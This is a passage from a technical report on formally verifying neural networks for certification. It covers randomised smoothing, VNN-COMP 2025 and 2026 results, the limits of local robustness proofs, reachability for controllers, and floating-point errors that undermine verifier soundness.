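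Making a network easier to verify barely reduces its accuracy on digits, but the loss is large for anything resembling a camera image, and a manufacturer would have to justify it. If a pedestrian detector misses more pedestrians in ordinary conditions, having proofs for more of its correct detections does not obviously make it safer.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty instead. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn the vote. The certified radius is

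$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $p$ is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses settings of this kind for CIFAR-10: $\sigma = 0.25$, 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 10,000 to estimate $p$, with a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. If $p$ is below one half, the classifier abstains. If $p$ is 0.9, the radius is 0.32. This is a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so it isn't directly comparable with the radii in the table above. The certificate covers a change of 1/255 to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image,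 which is a distance of 0.22, but not a change of 2/255 to all of them, which is a distance of 0.43.

The chance of error can be made very small with little loss of radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius from about 0.80 to 0.72. The chance of error also comes from noise that the computer generates, so the certificate, unlike EASA's generalisation bounds, doesn't depend on representative data.

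The practical drawbacks are more serious. The certificate applies to the vote, so the product has to use the vote too. Repeating the full procedure on every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would take about 300,000 runs of the network each second. A developer could use fewer copies in operation, but would get more abstentions or weaker guarantees.

An assessor also needs to know which kind of guarantee a tool has given. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, a verifier in the 2025 competition, offers exact guarantees but also includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic ones.

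### What "unknown" means to an assessor

In the worked example, the verifier returned "unknown" twice for a true specification. If the constant in the network were 1.9 instead of 2.5, the specification would be false, with a true minimum of −0.1, and the linear relaxation would give a lower limit of −1.1. The verifier's lower limit is negative in both versions, so an assessor can't tell from the limit alone whether the network is safe.

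The answer also depends on the verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three verifiers, now a few years old, with their default settings on 2,500 robustness questions about CIFAR-10 networks. At least one verifier settled 2,364 of the questions, but all three settled only 1,048. Of the 102 cases that at least one verifier proved robust, none was proved robust by all three. A manufacturer could therefore turn an "unknown" into an answer for the same network by switching verifiers.

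Counting "unknown" as a pass would defeat the purpose of a proof, but counting it as a failure can also mislead. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 88.23% of images correctly, and 73.26% under a strong set of attacks. The verifier proved 1.2% of the first 500 images robust. For the network trained for verification, accuracy was 81.55%, or 70.71% under attack, and the verifier proved 64.4% of images robust. A rule that treated every "unknown" as a failure would reject the teacher on almost every image, although the teacher classified slightly more images correctly under attack.

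An assessor should therefore treat "unknown" as missing evidence. The assessor could reasonably ask which verifier the developer used, how long it ran and whether anyone also searched the region for counterexamples. More time or a second tool might settle whether the property holds. If neither does, the safety case needs other support for that region, such as tests or a monitor that limits what the network can do.

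## How large a network can be verified?

The number of parameters (the weights and constants learned in training) is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. In 2025, the winning tool at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, each with a proof or a counterexample. It settled only 62.5% of the questions about two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

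### How the competition works

Each case in the competition combines a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related cases, such as one image classifier with 100 photographs. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. A verifier gets 20 seconds per case for a small sentence classifier, 100 seconds for many of the image networks and an average of 20 minutes for the network with 138 million parameters.

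The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team picks one of three: a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, one with 32 processors and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, or one with eight processors and a 16-gigabyte card. A manufacturer could rent far more computing power, but it might not help much. If each extra undecided ReLU doubles the work, a thousand times the computing power can handle only about ten more.

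Wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, and since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 cases therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track if they have at least one vote.

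### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, which left seven ranked tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 cases, and the extended track had nine benchmarks. These are the regular-track results from Kaulen and colleagues, with each tool's place in the following year:

| Tool | Score in 2025 | Cases settled in 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
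| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 7 | 12 |

NNV beat nnenum in 2025 despite settling almost 500 fewer cases, in large part because of the rescaling. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and received the full 100 points for that benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the same cases and received 68 points. A second scoring, which allowed for small rounding differences between machines, counted 19 of NNV's CIFAR-100 answers as wrong and put nnenum ahead of NNV.

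α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the regular track, but this figure flatters verifiers in general. Two-fifths of the cases came from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. All 124 cases that it failed to settle came from four benchmarks on classifying images, with 71 from CIFAR-100 alone.

VNN-COMP 2026 took place in Lisbon in July. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks, six extended benchmarks and 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won for the sixth time in a row, since *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) lists it as the winner of every edition from 2021 to 2025.

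Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation and returns "unknown" if neither works. It came ninth, ahead of four more elaborate tools. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers from ordinary ones.

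Seven of the nine extended benchmarks from 2025 moved into the regular track in 2026, including those with the largest network and the vision transformers. At least half of the teams must therefore have been willing to compete on them.

### What the winner settled

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks, under the stricter scoring. NNV reported more proofs on CIFAR-100 and Yolo, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its figures are not directly comparable.

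| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Violated | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for collision advisories | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays above or below a given number | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 9 | 12 | 100% |
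| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 94 | 5 | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Local robustness | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
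| Yolo | Unclear | 8,112 | Network still detects the object | 61 | 0 | 84.7% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Local robustness | 17 | 1 | 100% |

ResNets are image networks with connections that skip over layers. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. That computation uses several kinds of non-linear function besides ReLUs, which makes vision transformers harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size.

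A verifier can settle a case by finding a counterexample, so a high share of settled cases doesn't mean that the networks are robust. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 43 of 45 cases, all by finding counterexamples.

The published size of the Yolo network appears to be a copying error. The overview tables for both 2025 and 2026 give it 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. The input range and the upper limit on parameters match those of NN4Sys, a benchmark on databases and video streaming. Yolo has only one network, so it can't have a range of sizes, and its input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The figure of 22,000 parameters could be correct, since the proposers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. TinyImageNet has a smaller mismatch, since 9,408 inputs would be an image of 56 by 56 pixels, but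 the benchmark's description gives 64 by 64.

Verifiers have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu properties. When researchers first verified them, the cases took between a few seconds and several days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and nnenum needed less than two seconds for many of them.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

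The number of inputs that can vary often matters more than the size of the network. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can divide each input's range into 1,000 intervals, which gives a million small boxes, and compute bounds for each. Most ReLUs cannot change sign within a small box, so the bounds are tight. This approach is infeasible for a CIFAR-100 image, because halving the range of each of its 3,072 inputs would give $2^{3072}$ boxes. The lattice networks are also less complicated than their size implies, since many of their weights are zero.

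Some of the VGG-16 cases are easier than they look for a similar reason. The cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering a patch of three by three pixels. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 576 of the layer's roughly 3.2 million values. The rest are constants, and a verifier can ignore them. The network's size still makes each calculation slower and uses more memory, but it adds few cases to split. Kaulen and colleagues don't give the radii for the VGG-16 cases or separate the results by the number of pixels changed, so the 17 proofs are weak evidence that a verifier can handle a network of this size when every pixel varies by a realistic amount.

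Even the listed number of inputs can overstate the difficulty. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that use 400 to 800 sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Only 2 to 16 of these readings vary in the robustness cases, and six of the seven tools in 2025 settled every case in the benchmark.

A larger perturbation radius makes verification harder because it leaves more ReLUs undecided. MetaRoom's networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, about twice as many as the larger CIFAR-100 network, and they also have more inputs. α,β-CROWN still settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the regions are extremely small, with the camera moving by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by 0.00025 degrees.

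Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University devised a benchmark that targets undecided ReLUs. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose input can change sign within the region. The property and the correct answer stay the same, but the proof becomes harder. They started with ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, kept some of the original cases and tripled the time limit for the rewritten ones. nnenum, which had settled every ordinary ACAS Xu case, settled 11% of this benchmark in 2025, and α,β-CROWN settled 78%. The image networks probably account for some of nnenum's drop, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting alone.

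Training can matter as much as any of these, as De Palma's CIFAR-10 results showed. Ladner and colleagues report a larger experiment that Kaulen ran for a new 2026 benchmark. He trained six networks with recent methods for certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Data set and radius | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
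|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts. At the larger radius, widening made no difference, and there were fewer timeouts overall. This is partly because the networks trained for the larger radius misclassify over 40% of the images even before they are perturbed, so the verifier has nothing to prove for those. These networks probably also have tighter bounds, since training for a larger radius usually puts more weight on making the network verifiable.

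The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, and those attempts alone used almost five weeks of machine time. A manufacturer that wanted proofs for a large set of images would have to allow machine time for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

### How the choice of cases affects the share settled

Benchmark proposers often remove the easiest cases, because a competition needs cases on which tools differ. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, started from CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 1/255. It discarded every image for which an attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple form of bound propagation could verify. It then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

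Because of this, a manufacturer's own result might be higher than 62.5%. Suppose the attack finds counterexamples for 300 of 1,000 images and the simple method proves another 500. If the verifier then settles 62.5% of the remaining 200, 925 of the 1,000 images are settled, or 92.5%. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the same team removed the images that were easy to prove but kept some with known counterexamples, so the distortion is probably smaller.

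Other choices make verifiers look better. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks in 2022, and the current version keeps only two medium-sized ones. The vision transformers have just two or three layers, and their proposers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far fewer than ordinary networks do, so a manufacturer would be unlikely to put one in a product.

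Voting may also favour benchmarks that the tools can already handle. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the cases in the regular track but 81% in the extended track, whose benchmarks fewer teams had voted for. Many of the organisers enter their own tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose several of the benchmarks. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can more easily check for bias.

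Teams also have time to tune their tools. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the vote on benchmarks for 29 May and the final tool scripts for 30 June. To limit how far teams can tune to particular cases, VNN-COMP asks people who propose benchmarks for a program that generates the cases from a random seed. A team can then prepare for a particular network without knowing exactly which images it will be tested on. An engineer who runs the same verifier on an unfamiliar network with default settings may get worse results.

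The competition is still the best public evidence of what verifiers can do, because it runs the tools on the same cases and on comparable hardware. But a standard shouldn't use the competition's percentages as a forecast for a product. A manufacturer can get a better forecast by running a verifier on a random sample of its own cases, with its own network and radius.

### Networks in cars and aircraft

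Manufacturers rarely publish the size of the networks in their products, but the inputs can be compared. A two-megapixel colour camera, which is modest for a modern car, produces about six million numbers per frame. Software usually shrinks or crops the image before the network receives it, but it must keep distant objects visible.

Yolo is the competition benchmark most like a pedestrian detector. Its specification requires at least one box to still identify the object with enough confidence, similar to the driverless taxi's specification in the section on cars. The original YOLOv2 detector typically takes images of 416 by 416 pixels, so it has 64 times as many inputs as the benchmark version.

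An image of 52 by 52 pixels would be too coarse for that taxi, which has to detect pedestrians from 40 metres away. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the scene is about 46 metres wide at that distance, and each pixel covers almost 90 centimetres. A pedestrian would be about two pixels tall and half a pixel wide. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the same pedestrian would be about 70 pixels tall. Proving 61 of 72 cases on the small detector therefore doesn't establish that a verifier can handle a detector suitable for the taxi.

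The largest images for which any tool reported a proof in 2025 were VGG-16's, at 224 by 224 pixels. A different Collins Aerospace benchmark uses inputs closer in size to a real camera's images. Its network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, roughly the size of a 640 by 640 pixel colour image. Two tools settled all six of the benchmark's cases, but they did so only by finding counterexamples, so these results are not evidence that a verifier could prove a true property of such a network.

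Verifiers are much better suited to aircraft functions that don't use images. ACAS Xu's networks and the Collins networks for estimating component life have at most a few hundred thousand parameters, and several tools settle every case. Functions like these also suit EASA and the FAA, which want to start with less critical uses. A company that chose such a function for its first application could realistically offer proofs as part of the evidence.

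Some camera-based networks can be verified by attaching a second network that generates the images from a few inputs. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The attached network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier varies only these four inputs, and six tools settled all 60 cases in 2025. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so an assessor would need separate evidence that these resemble what the real camera records.

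Large language models, with billions of parameters or more, are far too large for these tools to verify. In safeNLP, a language model turns sentences into numbers, but the verifier checks only the tiny classifier that receives them.

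## What does a proof about one small region say about real use?

Most verified properties apply only to small regions around a few chosen inputs, and a network in use will rarely receive an input from inside one of those regions. The proofs can support claims about real use only with further assumptions.

### How much a region covers

The region of radius 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains at most $3^{3072}$ images. With 256 levels for each of the 3,072 numbers, there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, so the region's share of them is at most

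$$\left(\frac{3}{256}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-5932}.$$

Proving robustness around all 10,000 test images would raise the share of possible inputs covered to about $10^{-5928}$. A radius of 8/255 allows 17 levels per number, but the share for one image is still only about $10^{-3618}$.

These figures are correct, but they are a poor argument against verification, because nearly all possible images look like television static and it hardly matters how a network classifies those. It is more useful to ask how often a new real input falls inside a verified region.

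*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that even if a verifier had proved robustness around every training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, none of the test images would lie in a proved region. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and even the two most similar images in each digit class differ by well over that in at least one pixel. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel almost white, so images of two people's handwriting nearly always differ greatly in at least one pixel.

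A second photograph of the same scene can also fall outside the region. Suppose camera noise gives each of the 3,072 numbers an independent 1% chance of moving by more than one level. The chance that they all stay within one level is $0.99^{3072}$, or about one in 26 trillion. If the chance per number were 0.01%, about 74% of new photographs would stay inside the region. A manufacturer that wants a proof to cover camera noise therefore has to base the radius on rare large errors instead of typical ones.

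### Stable answers and right answers

No formula over pixels identifies the images that contain a pedestrian. Geng and colleagues point out that writing such a specification by hand is no easier than programming the recognition task itself. If engineers had the formula, they could use it in the driverless taxi instead of the network.

Local robustness relies on a person's label for one image and on the assumption that every image within a given radius deserves the same label. A proof shows that the network's answer stays the same within that radius, but the answer is right for all of those images only if the label is correct and the assumption holds.

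Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the assumption can fail. They took a digit classifier certified to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then looked for images within that limit that people would read as a different digit. They made some by hand and others with a program that started from the nearest training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts.

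Human judges read 88% of the handmade images as a new digit. The network agreed with the judges on only 12% of the handmade images and 60% of the automatically generated ones. The network kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed, but that answer was now wrong.

A radius of 0.4 is large enough to fade one pen stroke and draw another. Nobody would notice a change of 1/255, so this kind of error is mainly a danger at large radii. But distance can also mislead with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same Euclidean size to another copy of the original. Any region around the original that includes all noise of that size also includes the pineapple image.

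They also proved that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as solving the recognition task. Suppose a measure always put images of the same class closer to each other than to images of any other class. A program could then store one labelled example per class, find the stored example nearest to a new image and return its label. The label would always be right, so anyone who had such a measure could solve the recognition task.

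A standard that set a minimum radius would require wrong answers if that radius were larger than the smallest change that alters an image's true class. If the radius were smaller, the network could still fail on harmless changes further out. The right limit also varies from image to image. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to keep their answer after the true class had changed. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of failure when developers train against them simultaneously. The study used human labels because the algorithm from earlier work did not label the altered images correctly.

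### Rules over whole ranges

When a network's inputs are physical measurements, engineers can often write down the right answer. Each ACAS Xu rule covers a wide range of aircraft positions and speeds, so the 47 counterexamples that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 are encounters in which a network breaks a rule its designers wrote. Verifiers can handle such wide ranges partly because the networks are small and have only five inputs. The rules still leave gaps, because there are only ten for 45 networks and six of the ten apply to just one network each.

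A benchmark called cersyve covers a system's entire bounded state space. It concerns safety certificates, which are functions that mark some states as safe. In a common form, a certificate $V$ marks state $s$ as safe when $V(s) \le 0$, and the verifier has to prove two things for every state:

- If $V(s) \le 0$, then $s$ satisfies the safety constraint.
- If $V(s) \le 0$, then $V(s') \le 0$, where $s'$ is the next state under the network's control.

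Together, the two checks imply that a system starting in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs, which is far more than a local robustness proof can show. But the benchmark's systems have only two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A certificate that marked no states would also pass both checks, so an assessor needs to know how much of the state space it marks.

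These proofs depend on a model of how the system moves. LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about stabilising a small drone, replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. This leaves only ReLUs for the verifier to handle, but the proof applies only to the approximation. A developer would need a limit on the approximation error to extend the proof to the original equations.

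### Changes described by a model

Cameras produce too many numbers for rules like these, but a few numbers can describe some realistic changes to an image. One benchmark attaches to the classifier a generator that slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier reads every slanted version correctly. The combined networks have up to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs. Presumably 784 of the inputs are the original digit's pixels and the other eight describe the change. This property is more useful than one limited to a region of radius 1/255, because a visible slant lies far outside such a region, but each proof still covers only one original digit.

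In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. Developers normally train these two networks together, and the proof shows only that they agree. Checking whether either network is accurate for real roads requires real photographs.

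MetaRoom covers camera movement and uses images of 32 by 56 pixels. According to Ladner and colleagues, its specifications give each pixel the lowest and highest values that occur as the camera moves. The verifier lets every pixel vary separately within its range, so the region it checks includes many images that no camera position would produce. This probably makes it harder to prove properties for larger movements.

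The movement in MetaRoom is about 0.00001 metres in either direction. An indoor robot moving at one metre per second, with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, travels 3.3 centimetres between frames. Covering that distance would take about 1,700 regions this size, end to end, for one direction of movement in one scene.

### Networks in a control loop

Reachability, one of the four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, concerns controllers whose outputs affect their later inputs. To verify such a controller, a tool starts with a set of initial states and computes a set containing every output the network could give. It then uses the equations of motion to find a set containing every state that could follow, and repeats the process for each control step. Each set is usually slightly too large, and because the next calculation starts from it, the excess can grow until the set includes unsafe states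 the real system would never reach.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and none has more than 12 inputs. These four benchmarks show how far the proofs extend:

| Benchmark | Starting states | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control when the car ahead brakes | Gap of 79 to 100 metres, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it |
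| Quadrotor reaching a set height | Six position and velocity values, each between −0.4 and 0.4 | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it |
| Cart balancing a pole | Cart within 0.1 metres of the centre, pole almost upright | 10 seconds | One tool proved it for a smaller set |
| Spacecraft docking | 70 to 106 metres away along each axis | 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

JuliaReach, one of the four tools, could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking each of the six ranges to 1% of its original size, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. On the cart benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must analyze 500 steps. CORA verified this benchmark after shrinking each of the four ranges to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. The proved, violated and unknown cases are essentially the same as in 2025.

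The result can also depend on small details of the model. In a pendulum benchmark where the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, three tools proved that the pendulum stays within its limits. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and it found a violation under that assumption.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, shows how much the specification matters. An intruder is about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it. A network issues an advisory every second, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. When the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved the property for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together, the tools proved it only for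 19.5. The specification covers every choice the pilot could make, but the tools checked only these fixed strategies.

No advisory could have prevented the violation at 28.5 feet per second, so it isn't evidence against the network. Even if the pilot immediately pulled up as hard as the benchmark permits, at a third of gravity, the vertical gap would fall below 98 feet within two seconds. The proofs cover only ten seconds, and the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so the proofs end well before the most dangerous moment.

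### From local proofs to claims about use

Proofs about many small regions can support a broader claim if the regions are treated as a random sample. Ladner and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. A verifier proved that 66.04% of the images keep their correct label under any change within a radius of 2/255. If the test images are an independent random sample of the images the network will receive in use, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the network will classify at least 64.5% of future images correctly and would still do so under any change within that radius.

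This claim applies to new images even if none of them falls inside a verified region. Like EASA's test-based generalisation bounds, it assumes that the sample represents real conditions. It also doesn't identify which images belong to the 64.5%.

Undecided cases can add more uncertainty than sampling error. For a wider version of the same network, the verifier proved 60.28% of images robust and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the true share for the test set is between 60% and 75%. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* proposes verifying groups of regions together, since designers would ideally know about every relevant region.

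Another approach is to divide the whole operating domain into small boxes and prove the property in each. If the generator has four inputs, splitting each input's range into 100 intervals gives 100 million boxes. At one second per box, one machine would need about three years, though a company could split the work across many machines. Ten inputs would give $10^{20}$ boxes, far too many to check. Applying the proofs to real use also assumes that the generator can produce everything the camera might record.

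Geng and colleagues defined regions by which neurons are on or off. For the digit 1, they listed the neurons that were on, and those that were off, for at least 99% of the training images. A verifier proved that the network labels every input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit, compared with 0% for regions around training images. A product could check whether the proof applies to a new image by running the network once and looking for the pattern.

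*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) suggests that a pattern covering all the data from a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that class. That seems too generous, because the pattern comes from the network that the proof is meant to check. For each of the other nine digits, one to four test images of a different digit also matched its pattern.

The method did less well on photographs. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues used patterns only to narrow the regions around seven images with known counterexamples. At a radius of 0.12, the verifier could verify three of the seven narrowed regions. These proofs were possible because requiring the pattern excluded the inputs that fool the network, but an attacker or a faulty camera could still produce those inputs.

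Global robustness would remove the need to choose regions, but no useful classifier can satisfy it in its simplest form. A network that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and two inputs on opposite sides get different answers however close they are. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore require agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. If $\kappa$ is the confidence threshold, the condition for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ is

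$$\mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \kappa \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x') \ge \kappa \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x').$$

An earlier definition required confidence about only one of the inputs, and even networks that seemed secure could fail it.

Proving this condition means comparing two runs of the network for every possible pair of nearby inputs. The older version of the VNN-LIB specification language couldn't express such comparisons, but the version released in 2026 can. Athavale and colleagues analyse both runs together and track bounds on the difference between them. Earlier tools for this kind of robustness could handle 15 ReLUs, while theirs can handle networks with 500 ReLUs or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. That is enough for a network that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors, but a CIFAR-10 image has more than five times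 as many input values. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies case splitting to global robustness.

The confidence condition makes sense if a person or a backup system handles uncertain answers. In the driverless taxi, with a threshold of 90%, a tiny change could turn a 95% confident "pedestrian" into a 55% confident "no pedestrian" without breaking the condition. The manufacturer would have to show separately that the taxi slows down or otherwise responds safely whenever confidence is low. It would also need to know how often confidence is low, because a network that is never confident satisfies the condition automatically.

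## Does a proof hold on the hardware that runs the network?

A proof may not hold on the hardware that runs the network. Most verifiers prove properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the hardware rounds the result of almost every operation. The difference rarely matters for an ordinarily trained network in 32-bit arithmetic. However, a malicious supplier could build a network that passes verification but gets nearly everything wrong on the customer's machine.

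### One sum, two answers

Double precision stores a number with 53 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion, this leaves room only for even whole numbers, so a computer has to round $2^{53}+1$. Szász and colleagues use this to show that the order of operations matters. If the computer rounds down,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The usual rule, rounding to the nearest available number, gives the same two answers. Single precision has fewer digits, so it reaches this point at $2^{24}$, about 17 million. The sum $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double.

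Neural networks mostly compute sums. One unit may add up thousands of products, and software often splits the work among many processor cores. The order of the additions can then depend on the software library, the chip and how many images the network processes at once, and can even change from one run to the next.

This creates three separate problems for a proof:

- The verifier's own calculations can round in the wrong direction. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe an earlier tool that limits how fast a network's output can change. On a toy network with tiny weights, rounding turned this limit into zero, and the tool certified every output as robust to changes of any size.
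- The verifier and the product may use different precision. A developer might run the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic and the product in 32-bit or 16-bit.
- The product may add numbers in an order that the verifier didn't consider, even if both use the same precision.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would solve only the problem of its own rounding errors, because the product would still round.

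### Early attacks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard produced false proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained networks to resist attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, then searched the region the proof covered for an image that the real software misclassified.

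They did this for five ways of computing the same convolution layers, all available in the PyTorch library. Each way had its own pattern of rounding errors, so they had to search for misclassified images separately for each. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's weights and architecture can mislead CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, exploited rounding errors in a complete verifier's solver. The verifier reported networks as robust even though they had built them with hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on eight verifier configurations. Five caught the hidden behaviour, and the three that missed it all use some form of optimisation solver.

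### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if the limits it computes always contain the output of the exact network. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce.

Many verifiers aim for theoretical soundness by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting limits are correct for the exact network, but a deployed network can still fall outside them if it adds numbers in a different order. For example, a verifier that adds 1, 1 and $2^{53}$ in that order has nothing to round, so its lower and upper limits are both $2^{53}+2$. A deployed network that starts with $2^{53}$ loses each 1 to rounding and gets $2^{53}$, which is outside those limits.

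If the verifier knows the order in which the product adds numbers and follows it, its limits contain the product's answer. If it doesn't know the order, it would need to find the one that gives the lowest result. Szász and colleagues proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard but have not proved this.

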